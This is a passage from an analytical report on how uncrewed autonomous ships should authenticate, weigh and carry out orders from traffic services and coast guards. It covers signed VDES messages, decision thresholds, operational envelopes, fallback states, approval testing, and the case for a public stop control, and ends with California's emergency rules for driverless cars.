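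The Code also expects operators to exchange information and commands securely with third parties. For a voice order, the easiest way to do this is to call the traffic service back on a number the centre obtained beforehand, because calling a number the speaker has just given over the radio would not verify the order. The operator can start slowing the ship before making the call.

*The IMO sub-committee on navigation, communications, search and rescue (NCSR 13)*, the classification society DNV's report on the sub-committee's June 2026 meeting, describes an agreed scheme for moving marine VHF voice radio from analogue to digital in steps. Digital radio could carry proof of the speaker's identity along with the sound, but only if the standards require it and ships can check it.

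### Signed messages

A digital signature can show who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. The traffic service creates the signature with a secret key, and the ship checks it with a matching public key. If the message also includes the time and the ship's name, its software can reject an old order or one meant for another vessel.

When *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* appeared in March 2025, nobody had settled how to authenticate the messages that VDES carries for its users. VDES is slow compared with a mobile phone network, so the paper proposes ordinary digital signatures where the radio channels have room for them and another method for busy areas controlled by a shore station.

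In that method, called TESLA, the shore station adds a short code to each message, calculated with a key that only the station knows. It publishes the key a little later, and the ship uses it to check the messages it has stored. An impostor can't use the published key to forge orders, because by then ships no longer accept new messages made with it. The method saves radio capacity, but the ship can't be sure an order is genuine until the key arrives. It could begin slowing down while it waits.

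IMO's VDES standard now calls for equipment that can verify digital signatures and authenticate AIS messages. This is progress, but a ship can check an order's signature only if the traffic service signs the order. The standard does not specify a signature method.

Somebody also has to decide which authorities receive keys and how ships learn about those keys. A ship on an international voyage may need keys for dozens of traffic services, rescue centres and coast guards. If an authority forgot to renew its key, its genuine orders would look false to the ship, possibly during an emergency.

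A valid signature does not prove that the sender has legal power over the ship. A harbour master's signature would be just as valid a hundred nautical miles from the harbour as inside it, so the ship's software or its operator would still have to check where the ship is and what the sender may order there.

### When to obey an order that may be false

Until most orders carry signatures, a master will sometimes have to act on one that may be false. Suppose *p* is the probability that the order is genuine. L_obey is the loss from obeying a false order, and L_refuse is the loss from refusing a real one. The expected loss from obeying is (1 − *p*) × L_obey, and the expected loss from refusing is *p* × L_refuse. Obeying is better when:

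***p* > L_obey / (L_obey + L_refuse)**

In the running case, stopping for a false order might delay the ship briefly, while ignoring a real one could kill people in the water. If those losses are 1 and 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so the master should stop even if the order is probably false.

With the tanker close behind, a sudden stop could cause a collision. If the loss from obeying a false order rises to 50 and the loss from ignoring a genuine one stays at 100, the threshold is 50/150, or about 33%, so the master needs much better evidence that the order is genuine before obeying. The master can make obeying less dangerous by turning out of the tanker's way before slowing down. If that reduced the loss from obeying a false order from 50 to 5, the threshold would fall to about 5%.

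New evidence can also change whether the master should obey. Suppose the master thinks there is a 20% chance that the order is genuine, below the 33% threshold for obeying. The operator then sees smoke on the ship's camera. If smoke would be visible in 80% of cases with a genuine order but only 5% of cases with a false one, the probability that the order is genuine rises to 80%, and the master should obey.

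The formula leaves out a third choice, checking first. Suppose calling back adds a loss of 5 on the same scale, mostly from the delay, and always shows whether the order is genuine. If obeying a fake order loses 50, refusing a genuine one loses 100, and the order has a 20% chance of being genuine, the expected loss is 40 from obeying at once and 20 from refusing, so checking is best. If those losses are 1 and 100 and the chance is 90%, obeying at once has an expected loss of 0.1, so the master should stop first and check afterwards. The loss from checking also grows as the ship gets closer to the ferry.

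The loss figures are judgements, and the company has an interest in them. A company could make refusal look reasonable by counting every minute of delay as a large loss and giving little weight to harm to people outside the ship. If software uses such a threshold, the flag State should see the assumptions behind it before approving the ship, and the master should understand them.

A false order has no legal force, so ignoring one is not disobedience. But a master who mistakes a real order for a false one has still failed to comply, and a court would ask why nobody called the traffic service to check.

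### Easy obedience invites false orders

The main objection to a 1% threshold is that people would learn to exploit it. If anyone with a radio could stop an uncrewed ship, pranksters, thieves and hostile governments would have a reason to send more false orders. The formula treats the probability that an order is genuine as fixed, but it depends partly on how readily the ship obeys.

Suppose a ship receives one genuine order and two false ones in a year, and that obeying a false order causes a loss of 1 while refusing a genuine one causes a loss of 100. The total loss would be 2 if the ship obeyed all three orders and 100 if it refused them all. If the ship's reputation for obedience then attracted 200 false orders a year, the loss from obeying every order would rise to 200. Only about one order in 200 would be genuine, which is below the 1% threshold, so under the formula the ship would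 ignore every order it could not check, including the genuine one.

A false order might also do much more harm than a delay. A stopped ship can block a narrow channel and is easier for criminals to reach. If many ships use the same software, one false message could stop all of them at once. Crews on conventional ships can also be fooled, but they are less likely to all make the same mistake at the same time.

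This is a good reason not to treat every order alike, but a weak reason to ignore unsigned orders. A ship can require more evidence the more harm a false order could do. It might slow down on an unconfirmed voice call, require a call back before stopping in a busy channel, and require a signature or a conversation with a known officer before leaving its route for several hours. Shipping Australia's concern about faked distress signals mostly involves that last kind of order, because a false call for help could send a ship far off its route.

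Companies should also report false orders to traffic services, so that nearby ships can be more careful for a while. As more authorities sign their orders, ships could become stricter about unsigned ones. If ships did this too early, they would ignore genuine orders from small harbours and rescue services that had not yet bought the equipment to sign them.

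## Orders the ship treats as outside its approved operation

The container ship may receive an order that everyone agrees is genuine and still sail on because a design rule stops its software from carrying it out. The owner might then argue that the ship did not have to make the detour because the flag State had not approved that kind of operation. To judge that defence, a court would need to know what the flag State approved and whose actions the approval limits.

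### Five reasons why a ship may not carry out an order

A ship that appears to refuse an order to detour may be holding its course for any of at least five reasons, and the duty officer should respond differently to each.

| What happened | Example in the running case | What the officer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The order did not arrive | The ship's radio failed to pick up the call | Try another path, such as a telephone call to the centre |
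| The order arrived, but nobody understood it | The software took the order to be for the tanker behind | Repeat it in simpler words and ask for it back |
| The operator understood the order but did not trust it | The operator suspects a hoax and is calling the traffic service | Answer the call and confirm the order |
| A design rule blocked the order | The software may not leave its route and cannot reach the master | Find the master, and move the rescue boats in the meantime |
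| The master declined the order for safety | The tanker is too close for a sharp turn | Ask for the reason and agree on another way to keep the ship clear |

Only a master who hears an order and decides against it has refused it in the ordinary sense. When a design rule blocks an order, nobody has decided on that particular order. But somebody wrote the rule months earlier and the flag State accepted it, so the company can hardly call the result an accident.

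Repeating an order may help if the ship misunderstood it, but wastes time if the order is blocked. The ship should therefore automatically send the reason it has not complied, as it should when it turns for safety, for example "order received, master not reached, stopping in four minutes".

If the ship does not give its reason for refusing an order at the time, the authority may struggle to learn it later. In IACS's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the classification societies suggested that port and coastal States might also get a ship's logged data on request. The text that IMO adopted three months later does not include this suggestion.

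### What the flag State approves

The flag State starts its assessment from the concept of operations, a document that describes the ship and how the company will run it. It contains the operational envelope, which sets out what the whole ship can do and under which conditions. The envelope includes each system's operational design domain, the range in which that system works as intended. The table gives the definitions from IMO's Code in plainer words, with invented limits for the container ship.

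| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | The document describing the ship and its operation | Software navigates between two ports, supervised from a centre ashore |
| Operational envelope | The capabilities and limits of the ship as a whole | A stated sea area, waves up to four metres, at most ten ships within six nautical miles |
| Operational design domain | The range in which one system works as intended | The cameras need a mile of visibility |
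| Degraded state | A departure from normal operation or condition that could lead to a fallback state | Fog blinds the cameras, but the ship can still navigate safely by radar at lower speed |
| Fallback state | A predefined state for when the ship cannot stay within its envelope | The radar also fails, and the ship holds position |
| Contingency plan | Predefined actions for when the fallback state is not enough | The ship drifts towards the shore, and the company sends a tug |

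A ship can stay within its envelope even when one of its systems leaves its design domain, as the cameras do in fog. A ship that leaves its envelope and fails to enter a fallback state is in what IMO calls an "unsafe state".

The envelope was adapted from the design domain, which carmakers use to describe where an automated driving system can work. The design domain does not cover what the human has to do. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, added the division of work between people and automation because they expected most autonomous ships to depend on both. Lloyd's Register's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* also treats this division as part of the envelope.

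An order that the software can't carry out may still be within the ship's approved operation, because the operational envelope also covers what human operators do. In one of Rødseth and colleagues' examples, an operator controls navigation in port and in dense traffic, and both situations are inside the envelope. If the software can't plan a detour around a ferry but an operator can steer one, the detour may be well within the envelope.

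IMO's envelope includes a geographic area, so a two-mile detour could take a ship outside it even if the water there were deep, empty and well covered by the communications link. A company can avoid this problem by asking for an area with room for detours on both sides of the route. Rødseth and colleagues wanted to define an envelope by conditions, such as water depth and traffic density, without tying it to a named area. A company could then move its ship to similar waters by showing that each new use fell within an envelope the flag State had already approved.

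### The rule on changing the voyage plan

The design rule most likely to block a detour is paragraph 16.4.1.1 of IMO's Code, which requires the master to approve any change to the voyage plan. The master must also verify that the plan is correct. The rule keeps a software fault from sending the ship somewhere its master never intended, and it leaves one person answerable for the route.

Besides avoiding collisions, the software can deviate from the planned route within preset limits. If those limits were half a mile on each side, it could pass around a fishing boat but could not keep two miles clear of a ferry. If a larger deviation is needed, the software should alert the master.

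The master could approve some alternative routes before sailing. That would work for a channel that sometimes closes, but not for an emergency in an unpredictable place, such as a ferry fire. The master might instead approve a general rule, such as keeping out of any area that a traffic service closes and staying in water at least 15 metres deep. This probably would not satisfy the Code, because the master cannot verify a route that the software has not yet planned.

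The rule is one of the Code's "expected performances", which describe how a ship can meet a broader requirement, in this case that the voyage plan be safe. The flag State can also agree to waive chapters in this part of the Code, depending on how the ship will operate. A company could therefore ask for a narrow exception for emergency detours, though it would need good evidence that the software plans them safely.

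Another possibility is for the ship to make a short manoeuvre without changing its voyage plan. After studying a draft of the Code, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Foundation models on the bridge* that software waiting for an operator could make one such manoeuvre from a pre-approved set, provided that the operator could override it at once.

One research team's system uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text. The model receives a camera image overlaid with several short paths through open water, and either chooses a path or holds position. The team tested the system on 40 harbour scenes. Models that answered in under ten seconds understood most of what slower models did, and in scenes with a fire the system kept a greater distance than methods based on geometry alone. The team also tested the full sequence on the water, from the alert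 to the operator taking over.

Ten seconds is fast enough for the container ship. Software that classifies a burning ferry as a danger might start moving the ship away before anyone gives an order. But the tests did not cover orders from an authority, and a 120-metre ship needs much more room to turn or stop than a short harbour crossing provides.

### The argument that the order does not bind the ship

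The owner's defence can be set out in four steps:

1. The flag State's certificate fixes the ship's operational envelope.
2. Under paragraph 10.1 of the Code, nobody should use software beyond what the concept of operations provides for.
3. The detour would go beyond the concept of operations.
4. The order to detour therefore does not bind the ship.

The claim about the certificate is mostly right. A record attached to the certificate describes the concept of operations, including the ship's limits and fallback states. The February 2026 draft in IACS's paper included in its definition of the concept of operations that it "would be part of the certification". IMO dropped those words from the definition, but other parts of the adopted Code still treat the concept and the envelope as part of certification. If the company changes the concept, it should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment,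 which it can't do in the few minutes before the ship reaches the ferry.

However, paragraph 10.1 limits the use of software and does not stop a person from steering the ship. An ordinary autopilot cannot follow an order from a traffic service either, so the officer on the bridge switches it off and turns the ship. No court would accept that the order did not count because the autopilot was not designed to follow it. Under paragraph 8.7.2, the people responsible for an autonomous ship should likewise "always be able and prepared" to take over from the software.

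The claim that the detour goes beyond the concept of operations will often be wrong too. IMO's framework for writing the concept includes the local rules where the ship will sail. It also lists communication with traffic and rescue services among the matters to consider when describing the ship's limits. If a ship's route crosses a mandatory traffic service's area, its concept of operations should provide for that service's instructions, and an owner who left them out should not benefit from the omission.

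The software may also misjudge where the envelope ends. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) distinguishes a system that is outside its envelope from one whose internal model represents the envelope badly. An outdated depth chart, for example, could lead the container ship's software to reject a safe detour. Accepting a detour through water that is too shallow would be a worse mistake.

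Even if a detour were outside the ship's approved operating envelope, that would not entitle the ship to refuse the order. The flag State approves the ship, but its approval does not remove the coastal State's power to regulate traffic in its territorial sea. The Code's principle that an autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships supports this. The U.S. Coast Guard's work instruction asks operators for a concept of operations, but does not relieve them of their duty to comply with existing regulations.

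An owner might cite the certificate's accompanying list of authorised deviations from the rules. That list could help with rules that the flag State administers, such as equipment standards, but it is hard to see how the flag State could use it to excuse a ship from another government's traffic orders.

The defence would also reward poor design. If a ship could refuse orders outside its approved operation, a company could reduce its duties by seeking approval for as little as possible. A ship that could only follow a straight line would have to obey fewer orders than one that could manoeuvre well. Halog objects to ships built without rescue equipment for much the same reason.

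The owner's argument is stronger when it rests on safety. The envelope records the conditions in which the ship has been shown to work, and forcing it into other conditions could endanger people. If the detour led into waves that the ship could not handle, the master could decline it under SOLAS regulation V/34-1 and offer to stop instead. The envelope would be good evidence for that decision, but the master would still have to make it. Going half a mile outside an approved area in calm, deep water is probably much safer than carrying on towards people in the sea.

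This assumes that somebody can take over in time. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments on inland vessels in which operators could be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simplified situations. Surveys about conventional merchant ships suggest that people may need minutes to respond and understand what is happening. In another study they cite, operators supervising three vessels performed worse than those supervising one. A company that relies on human takeover to satisfy the Code therefore has to show how long its own operators take when supervising as many ships as they will in practice.

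Rødseth and colleagues offer a simple way to check this. *T*<sub>MR</sub> is the longest time an operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. *T*<sub>DL</sub> is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without help. The operator can safely be away from the controls only if:

***T*<sub>DL</sub> > *T*<sub>MR</sub>**

Each function has its own time limit, and the shortest one sets *T*<sub>DL</sub>. If the navigation software can manage alone for 30 minutes but the engine controls for only 12, *T*<sub>DL</sub> is 12 minutes. An operator who needs 20 minutes, roughly what Rødseth and colleagues assume for a sleeping crew, would be too late.

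An order can shorten the time operators have to respond even when the ship is working perfectly. Suppose the container ship is five nautical miles from the ferry when the traffic service tells it to keep two nautical miles clear. At 14 knots, the ship would enter the closed area in just under 13 minutes. To stop outside the area, it would have to begin stopping within about 8.7 minutes. The company should compare its operators' response time with that deadline as well as with *T*<sub>DL</sub>.

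### Why a fallback state may not be compliance

A company might accept that its ship must obey orders but say that it will enter a fallback state whenever it cannot carry one out. This is often sensible, but a fallback state is meant to limit danger after something has gone wrong, and an authority may need the ship to do something else.

Rødseth and colleagues call such a state a "minimum risk condition" because a fully safe one may not exist. A ship with a stopped engine can still drift ashore or into other traffic. In their example, the ship stops and holds position until an operator takes control. That would satisfy an order to stop if the ship stopped somewhere acceptable, but not an order to leave the area or a requisition to help the ferry.

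Holding position inside the rescue area might be the worst response, because the propellers would keep turning and the hull could block the rescue boats. The software might still report that the fallback had worked, because the ship was stationary and its machinery was in order.

Under the IMO's Code, that would be a failure. The response should avoid harm to human life and other ships, and the fallback state itself should not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. The container ship could have one for holding position and another for returning the way it came, with a rule for choosing between them. Giving the software enough information to choose is the hard part, because a position that is safe on an ordinary day may have people in the water after a ferry fire.

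Security rules can worsen this conflict. If a ship loses communications after a security incident, the Code calls for it to enter a suitable fallback state and be able to stay there until secure communications and control return. Suppose the ship is holding position in that state when a coast guard vessel radios it to move. The software is designed to distrust outside commands then, and the master cannot contact the ship to help.

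*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* describes identifying and verifying the right fallback behaviour as "non-trivial". For ships, the right behaviour depends partly on orders nobody can fully predict when the flag State approves the design.

### The detour with and without a data link

Suppose first that the link is working and the traffic service orders the detour by radio. The call takes three minutes to reach an operator who understands it, and the officer and the master then spend a minute each on the new route. By then the ship has travelled 2,160 metres and is 3.8 nautical miles from the ferry. To keep two miles clear, it now has to turn about 31 degrees, instead of 24 if it had turned at once.

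The delay while the master considers the new route is manageable. In the meantime, the operator can slow the ship or take manual control. IMO wants the manual override to be simple, independent of the navigation system and able to give control immediately. The voyage-plan rule doesn't prevent the ship from complying with the order, as long as the master answers.

Suppose the link fails just before the order. The ship's radio receives the call, but neither the operator nor the master can control the ship, so the result depends on what the company programmed it to do without a link. The distances in the table assume that the ship needs 1,800 metres to stop.

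| Programmed response | Where the ship ends up | Does it keep two miles clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4.0 nautical miles from the ferry | Yes |
| Continue for ten minutes, then stop | 1.7 nautical miles from the ferry | No |
| Follow the approved route until the link returns | At the ferry after about 21 minutes, unless collision avoidance turns it away | No |
| Return along the route already sailed | Farther from the ferry, if there is room to turn | Yes |

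Continuing for ten minutes may be a good response to a brief loss of signal, since stopping for every interruption would also be hazardous. In this case, it leaves the ship holding position inside the closed area. The ship's collision avoidance might steer it around the ferry, but its sensors could easily miss a person's head among the waves.

The order alone may not trigger a fallback, because it does not take the ship outside its operational envelope, and losing the link calls for a fallback only "when necessary". If the flag State has approved the ship to sail for half an hour without a link, the ship can head for the rescue area during that time and still be in normal operation under the Code.

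A company could close this gap by adding a condition to the envelope that the ship must be able either to carry out an order or to pass it to the master in time. A ship that could do neither would be outside its envelope and would have to enter a fallback state that took account of the order. The record attached to the certificate already has spaces for what triggers each fallback and how the ship responds, so a traffic service with a copy could look up what the ship was about to do.

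### Which orders the software should act on

Designers can have the software ignore outsiders, pass their orders to the master, or carry out a short list of public orders itself.

Ignoring outsiders' orders is the simplest choice and the hardest to abuse. Someone with a stolen radio could not divert the ship, and it would always be clear who was in charge. The software could still obey the collision rules and react to what it saw. The AI system that Christensen and colleagues built works roughly like this. It can take account of a flag warning of divers, but the operator at the remote centre is the one who can override it. However, a genuine order that reaches only the ship has no effect. This is tolerable if traffic services can always reach the centre and the centre can always reach the ship, but the centre cannot reach the ship when the link is down.

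Passing orders to the master fits existing law better. The master can question an unclear order, weigh it against the ship's safety and approve a new route. IALA's discussion paper *Implications of MASS from a VTS perspective* takes this approach for remotely controlled ships with seafarers on board, with the traffic service sending its instructions to the remote centre responsible for the ship.

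Under the European Commission's non-binding *EU Operational Guidelines for Safe, Secure and Sustainable Trials* (2020), the company running a trial names one contact point whom the authorities can reach throughout and who must have the power to suspend or abort the trial. If there is imminent danger, the authority must demand that the contact point stop the trial at once, but it should "under no circumstance" take command of the ship itself. For remotely controlled ships, the company should have a support vessel in the area in case it loses all control of the ship.

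A support vessel can deal with a failed link during a trial, but no company will send one on every commercial voyage. A ship that passes orders to its master therefore needs a rule for when the master does not answer. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjortoft and Rodseth, 2020) describes a similar criticism of the car industry's scale of automation. Inagaki and Sheridan wanted the scale to state explicitly whether a car would put itself in a minimum risk condition if its user failed to respond in time. A ship's designers should be just as explicit about what the ship will do when an order goes unanswered.

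The ship's software could carry out some orders directly, without waiting for the master. These might include "slow down", "stop" and "stay out of this area", each in a fixed format that leaves little to interpret. The software would first check that the order was genuine and that the ship could comply without hitting anything, and the master could cancel the manoeuvre whenever the link allowed. In its December 2024 draft, IALA already expects some exchanges between traffic services and ships to run from system to system, with no person at either end.

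If the ship carried out orders directly, it might act on false ones, and the master would lose the chance to object before it began to move. Staying out of a newly closed area might also require a change to the voyage plan, which the software may not make alone. Slowing down and stopping are easier to justify because neither requires a new route.

The best arrangement is probably for the ship to pass every order to the master and, if nobody answers before a deadline, to slow down or stop in a place the order allows. The deadline should depend on the ship's distance from the closed area. The container ship could reasonably wait three minutes at five nautical miles, but at three miles that wait would leave too little room to stop outside the area. The master should decide on every requisition, because a ship cannot determine alone whether it would help or get in the way.

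### What approval tests should include

Under the IMO's Code, companies should submit a plan to verify and validate an autonomous ship before approval. The plan should cover unexpected inputs, their sequence and timing, the limits of the ship's operating conditions, and its fallback states. Orders from public authorities fit these headings, but the Code does not mention them there, so a company could submit a plan that never tests how the ship responds to one.

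A flag State could ask for tests of four orders: slow down, stop, keep out of an area and go to a position. It could run each with the link working, with the link down and with the link failing halfway through the order. Repeating all of these with and without an answer from the operator gives 24 combinations. The tests should also include some harder cases:

- The traffic service orders a stop and replaces it with a detour a minute later.
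- A rescue centre's requisition conflicts with the detour.
- The requested route runs just inside the edge of the envelope, and then just outside it.
- The ship is already in a fallback state when an authority tells it to move.
- The operator is dealing with an emergency on another ship.

In each test, examiners should measure the time and distance between the order and the first useful change of speed or course. They should also check whether the ship ended up where the authority needed it and reported the right reason for any failure to comply. A ship that stops promptly in the middle of the closed area should fail, even if its fallback worked as designed.

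Simulation is the safest way to try most of these combinations, but under the Code it should not replace full-scale testing. Remote operators should take part in realistic scenarios before the ship gets its certificates. Traffic service staff should take part too, since engineers reading prepared messages are unlikely to interrupt each other or give an order in an unexpected form. The European Commission's guidelines partly cover this by recommending that a traffic service be able to verify that a ship on trial can interact with it.

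Tests of how the ship responds to orders will need to be repeated, because companies update their software. The Code calls for an additional survey after major changes, including updates that may affect how software works with other systems. That survey should include these tests whenever an update changes how the ship receives messages, plans routes or chooses a fallback state.

The results would help the governments preparing the mandatory Code, but they may come too late. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) explains that IMO can adopt the mandatory version before completing the experience-building phase. A flag State that wants that version to include tests of public orders would do well to run some now and give IMO the results before the text is final.

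## Whether public authorities should have their own stop control

When an uncrewed ship does not respond to an order, the authority has to rely on the ship's software or someone at the remote operations centre to stop it. A public stop control would let a traffic service, rescue centre or coast guard stop the ship directly, without the master's agreement. Whether that would help depends partly on what "stop" means, because a ship has no brakes.

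### What stopping a ship involves

One of the four meanings of "stop" is to take the way off a ship, which means ending its movement through the water.

| Meaning | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Engine stopped | The propeller no longer drives the ship, but the ship keeps moving | It coasts a long way and becomes hard to steer |
| Way taken off | The ship comes to rest in the water, usually after running its engine astern | It drifts with the wind and current |
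| Position held | Propellers or thrusters keep the ship in one place | They turn near people in the water and need power |
| Anchored | The anchor and chain hold the ship to the seabed | The water may be too deep, or the anchor may hit a cable |

The international standards body ISO (2013) measures stopping distance up to the point where a ship is "practically dead in the water". It has a separate measure for a ship that shuts down its propulsion.

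The limit of 15 ship lengths for an emergency stop comes from IMO's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability*, which assume that the engine goes full astern. Governments may relax the limit for very large ships, but never beyond 20 lengths. For the container ship in the running case, 15 lengths is 1,800 metres, and a typical ship of its size should do better. IMO's *MSC/Circ.1053*, which explains the standards, gives a formula for estimating the distance:

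***S* = *A* × ln(1 + *B*) + *C***

*S* is the stopping distance in ship lengths. *A* depends on the ship's mass and hull resistance, and is 5 to 8 for a cargo ship. *B* depends on the ratio of that resistance at the start of the stop to the engine's astern thrust. With a diesel engine, ln(1 + *B*) is 0.5 to 0.7. *C* allows for the distance the ship covers while its engine reverses. If reversing takes a minute, *C* is about 1.8 for a 120-metre ship at 14 knots.

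The container ship would therefore stop in 4.3 to 7.4 lengths, or about 520 to 890 metres, and take two to four minutes under the same assumptions. IMO offers the coefficients only as typical values, and shipyards preferably test stopping in deep, sheltered water, so an officer who does not know the ship should still allow 1,800 metres. Some ships need far more distance, such as the 300-metre steam-turbine oil tanker in IMO's example, which takes 15.5 lengths, or 4,650 metres, to stop from 15 knots.

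Cutting the engine is a much worse way to stop a ship than running it full astern. In the same model, if the container ship's engine stopped one nautical mile from the ferry, the ship would still be moving at three to five knots when it got there. Full astern would have stopped it at least half a mile short. The estimate is rough, because an idle propeller adds drag and a following wind pushes the ship along, but an official who cut the engine might cause the collision they were trying to prevent.

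The ship would also be harder to steer as it slowed. A rudder works best with the propeller driving water past it, and IMO notes that wind appreciably affects control when its speed is high relative to the ship's. A ship without power can run aground in a narrow channel or drift into the path of the ships behind it in a traffic lane. Even with the engine full astern, a ship usually veers to one side, which could endanger rescue boats there.

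Turning may be better than stopping. Under IMO's standards, a ship using full rudder should turn through 90 degrees within 4.5 ship lengths of forward travel, or 540 metres for the container ship. A control that cut the engine could prevent the manoeuvre most likely to keep the ship clear of the ferry.

### Override under the MASS Code

IMO defines overriding a system as taking over control of functions that software or a remote operator is running. Under paragraph 16.5 of the Code, people should be able to override the navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. The override should work immediately, be simple enough to use under stress, and be independent enough that a crashed program cannot block it.

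An operator who overrides a ship's software then has to steer the ship, but an official who pressed a stop button might leave nobody steering it.

The IMO does not give traffic services or other third parties an override. Only one place may control a ship at a time, so a traffic officer who took control would shut out the remote operator, who might be turning the ship away from a tanker astern. The traffic centre would presumably also have to meet the Code's standards for a remote operations centre, with a certificate, qualified operators and a place on the ship's list of approved centres. A traffic service could hardly do that for every passing ship.

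One mechanism in the Code resembles a kill switch. If somebody compromises the security of a remote operations centre, there should be a separate way to isolate the centre and shut down its communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state, or another control location takes over. The mechanism cuts off the centre rather than the engine, and the Code does not provide for an outside authority to trigger it. Still, designers who follow the Code already have to build a way to remove a ship from its operators' control.

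### Emergency stops on small uncrewed craft

Stopping the engine is a reasonable emergency measure on a small boat. Many motorboat drivers wear a cord that cuts the engine if they fall overboard, and a light boat soon comes to rest. Britain's rules for small uncrewed craft leave the main decisions to the owner, which limits their use as a model for a public stop control.

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Workboat Code Edition 3* covers remotely operated workboats under 24 metres long with nobody on board. It applies to British boats everywhere, and to foreign boats operating from British ports while they are in British waters. Owners or operators must develop measures to put the boat into a "safe state" in an emergency, a term that covers more than switching off the engine. The remote centre also needs enough emergency power to run all its critical equipment or put the boat into a safe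 state.

Owners must also have a procedure for authorising direct connections to the boat. An owner could use it to let a harbour master or the coast guard connect, but this would be voluntary. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703*, guidance on training remote operators, allows only one master in command at a time and gives that person overriding authority. A coast guard officer with an independent stop control would not fit easily into that arrangement.

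The Workboat Code has a simpler measure that would help on larger ships. It requires the owner's or operator's contact details to be on the outside of the boat, so a patrol crew alongside can read them and call. An officer in a traffic centre several miles away would need the same details in a database.

Classification rules offer less guidance. The ABS (2022) requirements for autonomous and remote control functions do not cover unmanned operations, and ABS considers fully autonomous, unmanned vessels case by case. The owner would probably have to work out with ABS how such a ship stops in an emergency and who can stop it.

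### The argument for a public stop control

The case for giving authorities a stop control rests on four premises:

1. A delay of a few minutes can cost lives.
2. The remote operations centre may be unreachable.
3. Boarding a moving ship takes too long.
4. The authority already has the legal power to order the ship to stop.

Minutes matter in the running case, but a quick stop helps only if stopping is the right manoeuvre, and the officer knows less about the ship than its master does. Conventional ships carry a pilot card, which summarises how the ship handles. The form in IMO's *Provision and Display of Manoeuvring Information* (1987) has spaces for how many seconds the engine takes to go from full ahead to full astern, its power astern and how many times it can start in a row, and also covers the thrusters and whether the anchors are ready. Without this information, an officer ashore would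 be guessing how the ship would respond. Uncrewed ships could reduce the problem by sending the card to traffic services as data, though a card filled in before sailing may not show that an engine has since lost power.

The best reason for a public control is that the operating centre may be unreachable. If the centre's link to the ship is down, the operator cannot stop the ship, but a command sent directly to the ship's own radio might still get through. If that command goes through the navigation software, the software can check what is around the ship and select a safe way to stop, but a software fault may be the reason the ship has not stopped. A command that bypasses the software would still work after such a fault, though it would stop the ship without checking its surroundings. A more elaborate independent system could have its own sensors and steer the ship, but it would then be a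 second navigation system with faults of its own.

A stop control that works without the centre also gives attackers a way into the ship, and the operators may be unable to block it. Digital signatures would keep out most impostors, but not somebody who had stolen an authority's key. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 uncrewed ships carry the control and that authorities order 20 stops a year. If they fail to reach the centre for one of those stops, the control can prevent at most one collision a year. If one unplanned stop in 50 causes a collision, an attacker who stopped all 1,000 ships would cause about 20 collisions, so one such attack every 20 years would cancel the benefit.

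If each key worked only in one traffic area with ten ships, an attack would cause 0.2 collisions on average, and it would take five attacks a year to cancel the benefit. A public control therefore looks like a bad idea with one master key but might be defensible with many local keys.

Boarding is slow. A coast guard boat 15 nautical miles away needs half an hour at 30 knots to reach the container ship, which would reach the ferry in 21 minutes. Disabling the ship also requires somebody to get close enough. But these obstacles have some value to shipowners, because a State that boards a foreign ship has to do so openly and risks a diplomatic dispute. With a remote stop control, a hostile State could easily stop a rival's ships and then blame a technical fault.

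A stop control that worked a hundred nautical miles from shore would also let a traffic service stop foreign ships there, where it has no power to order them to stop. Designers could make a ship reject stop commands when it is outside the sender's waters. The ship would then need a reliable position fix, and an attacker with a transmitter can fake satellite navigation signals.

Authorities have the legal power to order a ship to stop inside the territorial sea, but that power does not by itself justify giving them a stop control. An order leaves the manoeuvre to the master, who can depart from the order for safety, whereas a stop control gives that decision to the officer. The European Commission's guidelines on trials of autonomous ships also distinguish between the two.

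Taking that decision would also make it harder to establish who pays. If an officer stopped the container ship and the tanker ran into it, the container ship's owner would blame the State, the State might blame the ship's equipment, and the tanker's owner would probably sue everyone involved. Some governments could also claim immunity. Survivors might sue an authority for not using the control if an officer could have stopped the ship but let it sail on. Owners might also spend less on staff if they expected the coast guard to step in.

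A statute could deal with some of this by making the State pay for stops it had no power or no good reason to impose, and by stating that the owner must still keep the centre staffed. But the statute would be national law, and the ship, the centre and the tanker may come under three different legal systems.

On balance, the premises justify a reliable way to stop a ship whose control centre does not answer, but not a button that lets an officer cut its engine. California has faced a similar problem on its roads.

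### California's emergency messages to driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*.

Under these rules, a local emergency official can send a manufacturer a geofencing message, which marks out an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company, not the official, then directs the cars, and it has two minutes from receiving the message to do so. This limit seems to apply to the company's instruction, not to the departure of the last car. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the official sets how long the direction lasts and can extend it.

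Some commenters objected that the DMV's draft went beyond the 2024 state law on these messages, so the department reworded its definition of an "avoidance area" to match that law.

Police officers and firefighters at the scene have more direct means. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists access to a car's manual override and a two-way communication link with a response time of 30 seconds. Every year, manufacturers must update their plans for dealing with emergency crews. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that these plans must cover how to remove a car from the road, and that manufacturers must support training for the crews.

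Since July, police have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car commits a moving violation, without having to find a driver or prove what anybody knew. A similar notice to the company running an uncrewed ship would avoid much of the difficulty of proving that a master "knowingly" ignored an order, although a notice is much milder than prosecution.

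### The Waymo freeway ban

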